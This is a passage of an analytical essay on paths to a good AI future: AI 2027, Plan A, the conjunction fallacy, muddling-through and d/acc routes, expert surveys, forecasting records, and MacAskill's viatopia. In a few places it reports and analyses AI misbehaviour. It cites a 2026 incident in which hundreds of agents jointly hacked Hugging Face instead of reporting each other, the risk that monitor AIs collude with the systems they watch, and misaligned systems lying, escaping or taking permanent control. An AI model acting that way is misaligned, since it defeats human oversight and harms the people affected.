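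Some critics see joint control of the world's chips as a step towards dictatorship. Zvi answers that the controls are designed to be as limited as possible, and that restricting one kind of equipment is far from totalitarianism. Alexander counts this danger as a reason not to delay for too long, because once a small computer can train a dangerous AI, governments could prevent it only by watching almost everyone.

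The plan does concentrate power in two countries, the United States and China, which write the rules. Other nations join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and in return they get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. These terms may be generous, but the observers can't do much if the two powers later decide to keep more for themselves.

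Richard Ngo, who helped the authors improve the plan, calls it an optimistic forecast and complains that it is hard to tell which parts people should aim for and which are there only for realism. He would also prefer a slower handover to AI. So would the authors, who have published a supplement that separates their hopes from their predictions. But someone who reads only the story could easily conclude that they *want* AI to take charge in 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the plan as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

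### What both scenarios need

*AI 2027* reaches a good outcome through a last-minute rescue and Plan A through ten years of preparation, but both depend on the same conditions:

1. People in power see convincing signs of danger while they can still act. In *AI 2027* they get a leaked memo, and in Plan A a series of alarming incidents.
2. They give up some speed even though a rival is close behind.
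3. People can contain or shut down AI systems that may be misaligned and are about as capable as the best human experts, or somewhat more so.
4. People can read the reasoning of at least some advanced systems well enough to catch them lying.
5. AI systems do most of the research on alignment, and the research is honest and correct.
6. The United States and China avoid a war and reach an agreement that each can check.
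7. Governments share the new wealth with people who no longer have jobs.
8. Whoever controls the most powerful AI doesn't use it to take permanent control, even though nobody else may be able to stop them.

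## How plausible are the success scenarios?

*AI 2027* and Plan A are persuasive partly because they explain how each event leads to the next. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, a leaked memo causes a public outcry, which makes the government step in. But each event is another chance for the real world to go differently. A more detailed story is therefore less likely to come true as written, even though it often sounds more likely.

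### Why details are convincing

Two things can't both happen more often than one of them happens. In symbols,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A).$$

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment in which 142 students read about an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

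Training in statistics helped only partly. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake. Doctors did much worse when they ranked a patient's symptoms by probability. They ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one above the rare symptom alone 91% of the time.

The experiment closest to AI scenarios tested professional forecasters. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for both events, even though two events together can't be more probable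 than either one alone.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. A break in relations would have been fairly likely if Russia had invaded Poland, and the forecasters let that influence their estimate of how likely both events were.

Some psychologists attribute part of the Linda result to its wording. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, and people make the mistake much less often when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. Wording explains the forecasters' mistake less well, because they gave percentages and each of them saw only one of the two questions. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the result to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

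The same warning applies to stories about disaster. The other ending of *AI 2027* also specifies who builds what, in which month, and how people die, so a reader who distrusts the slowdown ending for its detail should distrust both. It makes more sense to estimate the chance of a whole family of futures, such as all those in which the United States and China slow AI down together. *Plan A* does this when it estimates the chance of something like its plan.

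### Multiplying the steps

Tversky and Kahneman also warn that judging a plan by its story makes success look too likely. A plan succeeds through a series of steps that each seem likely and are easy to narrate, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

Suppose a plan for AI needs six things to happen. Officials recognise the danger in time, the United States agrees to slow down, China agrees too, inspectors catch any cheating, alignment research succeeds, and the people who control the AI share their power. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all six happen is

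$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

So the plan will probably fail, even though each step will probably succeed.

But humanity may not depend on one plan. Suppose there are two other routes to a good outcome, each with a 20% chance of working, and all three routes are independent. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.26) \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53.$$

A future that looked unlikely when there was only one way to reach it is now slightly more likely than not.

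These are invented numbers, and the assumption of independence matters a great deal. The steps probably have causes in common. For example, if aligning AI turns out to be easy, inspectors and governments will have an easier job too. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is "easy", so that each step has a 95% chance, or "hard", so that each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six succeed rises to

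$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.95^6 + 0.65^6\right) \approx 0.41.$$

The steps now tend to succeed or fail together. If they were perfectly correlated, the plan would have the same 80% chance as a single step. This correction applies only if 80% is the chance of each step considered alone. If it is the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, it already includes the correlation, and the plan's chance stays at 26%.

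Correlation between routes has the opposite effect, because a backup is worth less if it fails whenever the main plan does. Suppose each backup has a 35% chance of working in the easy world and a 5% chance in the hard one, which still averages 20%.

| Assumption | Main plan works | At least one of the three routes works |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 26% | 53% |
| Steps are correlated, backups are independent | 41% | 62% |
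| Steps and backups all do better in the easy world | 41% | 53% |
| Backups work only when the main plan works too | 26% | 26% |

People can make the same mistake with risks. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports an MIT study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The experts thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody took further action. The researchers say nobody should combine these figures, because the categories overlap. For instance, an AI-assisted cyberattack could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Someone who treated the 18 risks as independent, each with a chance of exactly 10%, would get an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers' definition of a catastrophe also includes financial losses of $100 billion, so it covers events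 far less severe than human extinction.

### Does success or failure need more to go right?

Optimists tend to think that disaster requires a long chain of events, as Pinker does when he complains about one dubious assumption after another. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues instead that success requires many things to go right, and that most possible outcomes are ruinous. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse. To avoid ruin, people need to solve the technical problem of alignment and find a way of using AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world with it, and the organisation that builds it has to work well enough internally to carry this out. If each of these had an even chance, independently of the others, the chance of success would be only 12.5%.

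MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that AI could overtake people in several ways. AI might think faster, be better at mathematics, or improve with more computers. Any one of these advantages could be enough, so a sceptic has to explain why none of them would be.

One reply is that a failed step doesn't always ruin a plan. Suppose a woman's journey to work depends on 20 things, such as hearing her alarm and catching her bus, each with a 95% chance. Multiplying them gives a 36% chance that she gets there. But she gets there almost every day, because if she misses one bus she takes the next. Soares would answer that there may be no second chance after a superintelligence escapes. Whether to multiply the probabilities therefore depends on whether people get only one attempt, and the claim that they do is one of the weakest parts of the case for expecting disaster.

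Another reply is that the many routes to ruin share assumptions. An AI that thinks faster than people and one that is better at mathematics are both harmless if they have good goals or let people correct them. If alignment is easier than Soares thinks, most of his routes no longer lead to ruin.

Extinction would also require more than the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and that some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Even if an AI-caused disaster destroyed every government, something further would have to kill all the survivors. This is a good reply to the claim that everyone will die, but a weaker reply to Soares's claim about ruin, since AI systems could leave some people alive and still take permanent control.

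As with the small-target argument, the answer depends partly on whether success means eutopia or just survival. The main dispute is about the cases in between, where people survive but permanently lose control.

Preventing one kind of failure can also make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of allowing only governments and trusted companies to use the most advanced models. This would make it harder for a terrorist to get help with a weapon but easier for a small group to take power. A planner therefore can't simply raise each of the six steps from 80% to 95%, one at a time.

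### Muddling through

Plan A requires a lot from governments. In "Success without dignity" (2023), Karnofsky describes a much less demanding route. The title responds to an essay in which Yudkowsky, who expected humanity to lose, proposed that it should at least try to die with dignity. Karnofsky thinks humanity would have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

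In his account, companies first build AI systems roughly as capable as people. They take fairly ordinary precautions, such as checking more carefully what they reward, testing the systems in unusual situations and using some systems to watch others. These turn out good enough. The companies then run huge numbers of these systems to do safety research and to guard against more dangerous AI.

For this to work, roughly human-level systems must be fairly easy to align, and the systems that monitor others must not collude with them. The companies also need enough time to get useful work out of these systems before someone builds a superintelligence.

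The MIT study gives this view some support. When the experts assumed that people would take reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. That is only their judgement, but it suggests modest efforts could prevent a lot of harm.

Events in 2026 were less encouraging. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked together, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Companies therefore can't assume that AI systems will report each other. But those agents had the same goal, and a system whose only task was to catch the others might have behaved differently.

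Companies also look likely to have less time at the human-level stage that Karnofsky relies on. In November 2026, the research group METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. METR measured the speed by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. If the estimate is right, companies may pass through the human-level stage in months instead of years.

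### Tools and defences

Companies could also avoid building the most dangerous systems. The Foresight Institute has developed two pathways based on this idea, "tool AI" and "d/acc", which Erkers described on the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

In the tool AI pathway, a hospital might have one system that designs cancer drugs and another that reads scans, but neither would pursue plans of its own or be able to run the hospital. The pathway assumes that such tools could deliver most of the benefits people want from AGI. It also assumes that companies and governments would give up autonomous agents, even if a rival could make a fortune by selling them.

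The second assumption looked much weaker by late 2026, when companies were already running agents like those that hacked Hugging Face. A customer who wants a job finished overnight will usually prefer an agent to a tool that waits for instructions, so some authority would probably have to forbid or limit agents. That would bring back many of Plan A's enforcement problems.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term d/acc, which stands for defensive acceleration, among other things. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses and software that is hard to hack. They also want many groups to have these technologies, so that no government or company can dominate the rest. The pathway assumes that defence can keep up with attack and that a world with many owners of powerful AI would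 be stable.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026 shows why this is difficult. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. If everyone gets the model at once, the thief may exploit a flaw before the bank repairs it. If only trusted organisations get it, they gain power over everyone else, which d/acc is meant to prevent.

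### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the world may not need a special plan to avoid an AI takeover. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Similarly, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to test it, train its doctors, change its procedures and satisfy regulators.

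In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, society has time to find and fix problems with AI. People control AI much as they control other complicated machines, through audits, limits on access and systems that shut down safely when something goes wrong. More and more human work consists of supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society good at recovering from accidents than try to stop AI from spreading.

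"AI as Normal Technology" assumes that AI will keep spreading slowly even if its abilities grow quickly, and that greater intelligence won't by itself give a system enough power to escape human control.

So far, people who doubted that AI would transform the economy have been mostly right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly confirmed the first, which makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little.

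But rapid change may be most likely inside the AI companies. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to let a model write its research code, and its staff already know how to use the model. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI could be transforming the work of the people who build it while most hospitals and factories operate as before. Daily life might then seem normal until shortly before an intelligence explosion.

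These less demanding routes all work better if progress is slow. An intelligence explosion would give Karnofsky's companies less time, help attackers surprise defenders, make ordinary regulation too slow, and threaten Plan A as well. Because all these routes share this risk, they are poor backups for each other, and treating their chances as independent would make success look too likely.

### What AI researchers expect

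AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest large survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The 10% median that Hanania cites for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power comes from this survey. The average was about 18% because some respondents gave very high figures.

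A year earlier, the median had been 5%. The average had hardly changed; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts it at 16.2% in the 2023 round. So the typical researcher had become more worried, but the group as a whole had moved much less than the doubled median suggests.

Many of these researchers expect a good outcome but still think a terrible one is possible. In the 2023 round of the survey, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

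Two surveys provide smaller pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, after the year's most alarming incidents. In that survey, 48.5% of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat bad and 9.7% extremely bad.

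The researchers who called AI's long-run effect "good" may not expect the world of *Machines of Loving Grace*. A person could give that answer if they expected AI to cure a few diseases and make offices more efficient. The surveys support the view that catastrophe is less likely than not, but they provide little evidence about how likely a near-best future is.

There are also good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Small changes in a question can shift the answers by decades. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098.

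The answers depend just as much on who is asked. When researchers asked the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard a similar question about extinction, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

A commenter on Hanania's essay about experts suggests that some people may give a low chance of disaster because they expect governments to restrict AI. A politician who decided against restrictions because of these low estimates would remove the reason they were low.

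Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. In Normal Tech, they compare these estimates to a forecast about aliens. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence instead of trusting the number. They aren't against forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects forecasts about AI, but researchers can check most of those within a few years.

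### How good have AI forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

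The table gives some of the forecasts Todd checked. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| A time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | AI reached it in April 2026 |
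| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| $38 billion in yearly revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | AI researchers | AI solved one in September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the same AI Impacts survey as the 10% estimate for extinction or loss of power. Researchers who were wrong by 28 years about mathematics may also be wrong about the danger, but it isn't obvious whether their estimate is too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for a superintelligence, but AI systems that could help with safety research would also arrive sooner.

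Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Some groups have also changed their forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that in spring 2026, the typical superforecaster expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the typical expert did and nine years earlier than the public did.

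Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The good record of company leaders is therefore a reason to take Amodei seriously about when powerful AI will arrive. It is a weaker reason to trust his forecasts about cancer and lifespans, because those outcomes also depend on clinical trials, hospitals and governments.

*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario describes. Its accuracy so far doesn't help much in judging which of its endings is more likely, because the same rapid progress leads to both the slowdown and the disaster.

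Plan A's starting date of 2029 now looks late. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Most of the AI safety community still expected the worst dangers to be a few years away. Company leaders also seemed like they might accept a slower pace. In September, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei had publicly called for it, Insider.gr reports. But if Kokotajlo is right, the United States and China would have to agree on inspections about two years earlier than in his own plan, or try to negotiate them after the intelligence explosion had begun.

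## What should society aim for if no one knows the ideal?

Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, think that even if governments act in time and people keep control of AI, humanity would probably miss most of what it could achieve. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill complained that companies are building AGI without any picture of how people should live alongside trillions of AI beings, and said he has "no clue what that good society looks like" himself. He therefore wants people to aim for a society that could work that out.

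### Why survival might not be enough

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that did terrible things, such as keeping slaves or denying women basic freedoms. Many people, sometimes including the victims, didn't notice that anything was wrong. These practices came mostly from moral beliefs rather than poverty, so greater wealth alone would not have ended them.

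Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are probably making mistakes just as serious. Their main example is factory farming, which may cause enough suffering to cancel out most or all of the improvement in human lives over the past few centuries. Readers who don't care about farm animals can probably find another example. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care equally about everyone in the world can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Nearly every moral view implies that we are getting something badly wrong today.

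Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would gladly settle for this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still have a serious flaw that its citizens don't notice.

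Suppose these happy people own billions of digital servants, which are conscious and enjoy their work because somebody designed them to. If it is wrong to own a conscious being, even a happy one, this society has brought back slavery on an enormous scale, even though the servants will never complain. Giving the servants full rights might not be safe either. They could multiply much faster than humans and soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if there is something especially valuable about human values.

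The citizens could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experiences matter, they are wasting resources on art and friendship when those resources could support far more bliss. But if knowledge and friendship matter too, a society that turned everything into machines for feeling bliss would lose almost everything worth having. People today rarely have to choose between these views, because better health and more money help on either one, but a very advanced society would have to choose.

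### How one flaw can ruin a good world

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, as Yudkowsky in effect thinks it is for some human values. As an invented example, give the common-sense utopia a score between 0 and 1 for happiness, freedom, diversity, knowledge and the treatment of digital beings. It scores 0.95 on the first four but only 0.05 on the last. The average is 0.77, which looks excellent, but the product is

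$$0.95^4 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04.$$

Making the other four factors perfect would raise the product only to 0.05. Improving the treatment of digital beings from 0.05 to 0.10 would double it. If the model is right, a rich and happy society should put much of its effort into finding whatever it is doing worst, which may be something nobody is complaining about.

In one model, a future's value is the product of five random scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The average future is then worth only about 0.03, and the best future in a thousand is worth 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures are at least half as good as that one.

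The pessimistic result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society that thinks carefully about animals may also think carefully about digital beings. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best in a thousand. In one respect, though, the model is too optimistic, because it has no scores below zero and cannot represent a future worse than extinction.

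### Which ethical views make the target narrow?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who would take the gamble thinks the utopia is less than 60% as good as the near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "fussy" if it implies that very few of the futures we are likely to get are at least half as good as the best feasible one, and "easygoing" if it implies that many are.

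Some views are fussy because they have no upper limit on value. If twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, a civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. Even a civilisation that used all of them could fall far short, because the best uses of matter and energy may be far better than typical ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They suspect Russell was exaggerating, but think other kinds of minds might have even better experiences.

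Setting an upper limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference. If the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it still roughly doubles the value humanity adds.

An easygoing view has to limit the value of humanity's own contribution. Even then, much depends on how it combines good and bad. Suppose $G$ is the number of star systems full of good lives, $B$ is the number full of equally bad ones, and

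$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

so that one good star system gets halfway to the maximum value of 1. A civilisation has a million good star systems and one bad one. If the view values the good and the bad separately, the total is

$$f(G) - f(B) = f(1{,}000{,}000) - f(1) \approx 0.5,$$

so a single bad star system cancels half the value of a million good ones. If the view first subtracts the bad from the good, the total is

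$$f(G - B) = f(999{,}999) \approx 1.$$

| Ethical view | Is the target narrow? |
|---|---|
| Value has no upper limit | Yes, because people must use nearly all resources in nearly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Yes, because humanity's share is too small for the limit to matter |
| Humanity's contribution has a limit, and good and bad count separately | Yes, because people must prevent almost everything bad |
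| Humanity's contribution has a limit, and the bad is subtracted first | No |

The last view is the only easygoing one here. On this view, a future with a million good star systems and a million bad ones would be worth 0, the same as extinction, but adding one more good star system would raise its value to 0.5. It seems absurd that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves half of everything possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think easygoing views are probably wrong.

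Some fussy views are just as hard to accept. A view that sets no upper limit on value implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around our own sun. Most people would find that gamble monstrous. They might also refuse it for a reason unrelated to the size of the prize, such as a duty not to risk the lives of everyone alive now. I think the case for a narrow target is good, but it is much weaker for people who reject this kind of gamble.

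A person who isn't sure which view is right could average them, but the result depends on the method. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and an ambitious one with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One way of averaging makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction, and another makes it much better than the cautious plan. There is no agreed way to choose between these methods, so a government can't use the argument to decide how much safety to give up for a better future.

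### Would people find the target anyway?

Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. In 2025, Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, published his and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise*, which considers whether people might reach a near-best future in the same way, by trying to.

The most hopeful possibility is that everyone works out what is good, perhaps with help from superintelligent advisers, and then wants to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this would happen, though a surprising number of people who read their early drafts expected it even under a world dictator.

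People already agree on a lot, but mostly on things like health and money, which help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. People with different goals may then want very different futures, even though they want similar things now.

Past moral progress is also a weak guide, since it often happened because wronged people, such as women and enslaved people, campaigned for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill every day cannot protest, and engineers could design digital beings that never want to.

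Good advice helps only people who are willing to take it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and citizens might choose AI advisers the same way. An adviser that had thought for the equivalent of a million years might also be hard to understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Perhaps people will become so rich that they run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. Today's billionaires are weak evidence for this. They have about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

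Agreement looks doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. But only a very narrow target requires such precise agreement. On an easygoing view, rough agreement about happiness, freedom and cruelty could be enough.

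### Trade between value systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise. A collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them without being one of the world's richest people, because the owners would usually rather have the money. People with different moral views could trade similarly. If most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a small group wants as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep our galaxy and let the others have the rest, which would give both groups nearly everything they want.

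Some groups could even share the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both. But two groups have little to trade if each wants to fill every galaxy with temples to its own god.

Threats could ruin these bargains. If Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat thousands of them unless he gives her what she wants. If bad things matter more than good ones, the world could lose most of its value even if people carried out only a few such threats.

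Trade also requires many people to have something to offer. If a handful of people control everything, there is a good chance none of them has the right values, and nobody else can bargain with them. A democracy can fail too if the majority bans something it hardly cares about but a minority values above everything else.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guessed that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of arguments like these, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis. These figures are personal guesses, but they explain why he thinks work on improving the future may matter about as much as work on survival.

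### Four answers

Suppose that in 2040 several companies can send robots to settle the asteroids and, eventually, other stars. Governments have to decide who owns what. The robots' owners may end up with nearly all the resources that humans will ever reach, so the effects of a mistake could last a very long time. The four main ideas about what society should aim for would lead to different decisions.

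*Utopianism* means deciding what an ideal society would look like and building it. For example, a utopian government would work out the best use of space and divide up the stars to match. MacAskill objects in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described perfect societies that now look horrible. He expects our ideas to look just as bad to our descendants.

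Utopian thinking still has defenders. In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, a review of a new book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely, McManus (2026) thinks that utopians at their best offer "hope without guarantees". Cave (2026), who worked on the British survey of hopes and fears about AI, makes a similar case about AGI in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, written for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute. He thinks avoiding an apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide how they want AGI to change society. He wants to learn from the disasters of the 20th century, and proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope" that uses AGI to help create the conditions in which people can flourish. This is closer to MacAskill's position than the word "utopianism" suggests, because people can create good conditions without deciding how everyone should live.

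*Protopia* is steady improvement without an ideal society in view. Kevin Kelly coined the word in 2011, and calls it "more a direction than a destination" in *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026). He imagines a world that gets 1% or 2% better each year. Nobody would notice the change in one year, but after a century the world would be

$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7 \quad\text{to}\quad 1.02^{100} \approx 7.2$$

times as good. Kelly doesn't expect problems to disappear, because inventions bring new ones. Ships led to shipwrecks, and he expects AI to cause the greatest problems people have ever had. But each round of problems and solutions leaves people with slightly more choices. Three hundred years ago, most people could only be farmers, and now they can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers.

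MacAskill considers the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, a forerunner of protopia. A protopian government might let companies start mining asteroids and change the rules whenever something went wrong. This approach has worked well for roads and libraries, which people can rebuild, but it is riskier when an early decision may be hard to undo, such as one that gives away a galaxy. Making one improvement at a time may also lead to a society that no small change would improve, even though a very different society would be better. MacAskill also objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and protopia gives no way to decide which to fix first.

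MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed the *long reflection*, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. A government that took this approach would leave other stars alone until the debate was over. Without AI, the debate could take centuries, but MacAskill now thinks AI could do so much of the thinking that it might not take long.

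MacAskill uses the word *viatopia*, meaning "by way of this place", for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future. The long reflection is one form it could take. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", where many communities try out different ideals and anyone can leave a community they don't like.

MacAskill compares viatopia to higher ground, where lost hikers can look around before they choose a route. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things a society would find useful wherever it was going:

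- plenty of material wealth
- scientific knowledge and advanced technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

A viatopia also needs to be able to control its direction, so it would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, make decisions in ways that favor better arguments, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overthrow it. For example, it might let companies mine asteroids under 20-year leases, so that later generations could change the rules. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends similar measures, including delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

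### Is viatopia too vague?

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a forum version of the viatopia essay, adds a formal definition. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. If the expected value of a typical world that survives is 5% to 10% of that best future's value, as MacAskill guesses, a viatopia's prospects would be at least five times as good. Reaching viatopia would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe.

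Nobody could use this definition to check whether a real society qualifies, because they would need to know how good its possible futures are. David Mathers, who commented on the essay, asks why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The analogy of the lost hikers is a partial answer, because hikers can see which way is up without knowing where the nearest village is. But the hikers already know they want to reach a village, while people who disagree about the value of technology may not agree that more of it is an improvement.

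Another commenter, Simon, asks when supporters of viatopia and protopia would recommend different actions, since both want wealth, knowledge and peace. They would differ most clearly when a quick benefit would close off later choices. A permanent sale of asteroid rights might pay for a decade of free health care, which protopians could reasonably count as an improvement. Supporters of viatopia would insist on a lease, even if it raised less money.

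Viatopia is less helpful when the goods it aims for conflict. MacAskill criticises protopia because it doesn't settle whether to speed AI up for cures and wealth or slow it down for safety. But his own list includes both wealth and low risk without ranking them. He says the list is provisional and that later essays will be more concrete. For now, viatopia is more useful as a reason to reject irreversible decisions than as a plan for running a country.

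### Is keeping options open neutral?

Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* describes MacAskill's book as, at its best, "an exercise in not knowing". In the book, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He argues that we should keep society open to change so that later generations, who will probably understand more than we do, can still shape it.

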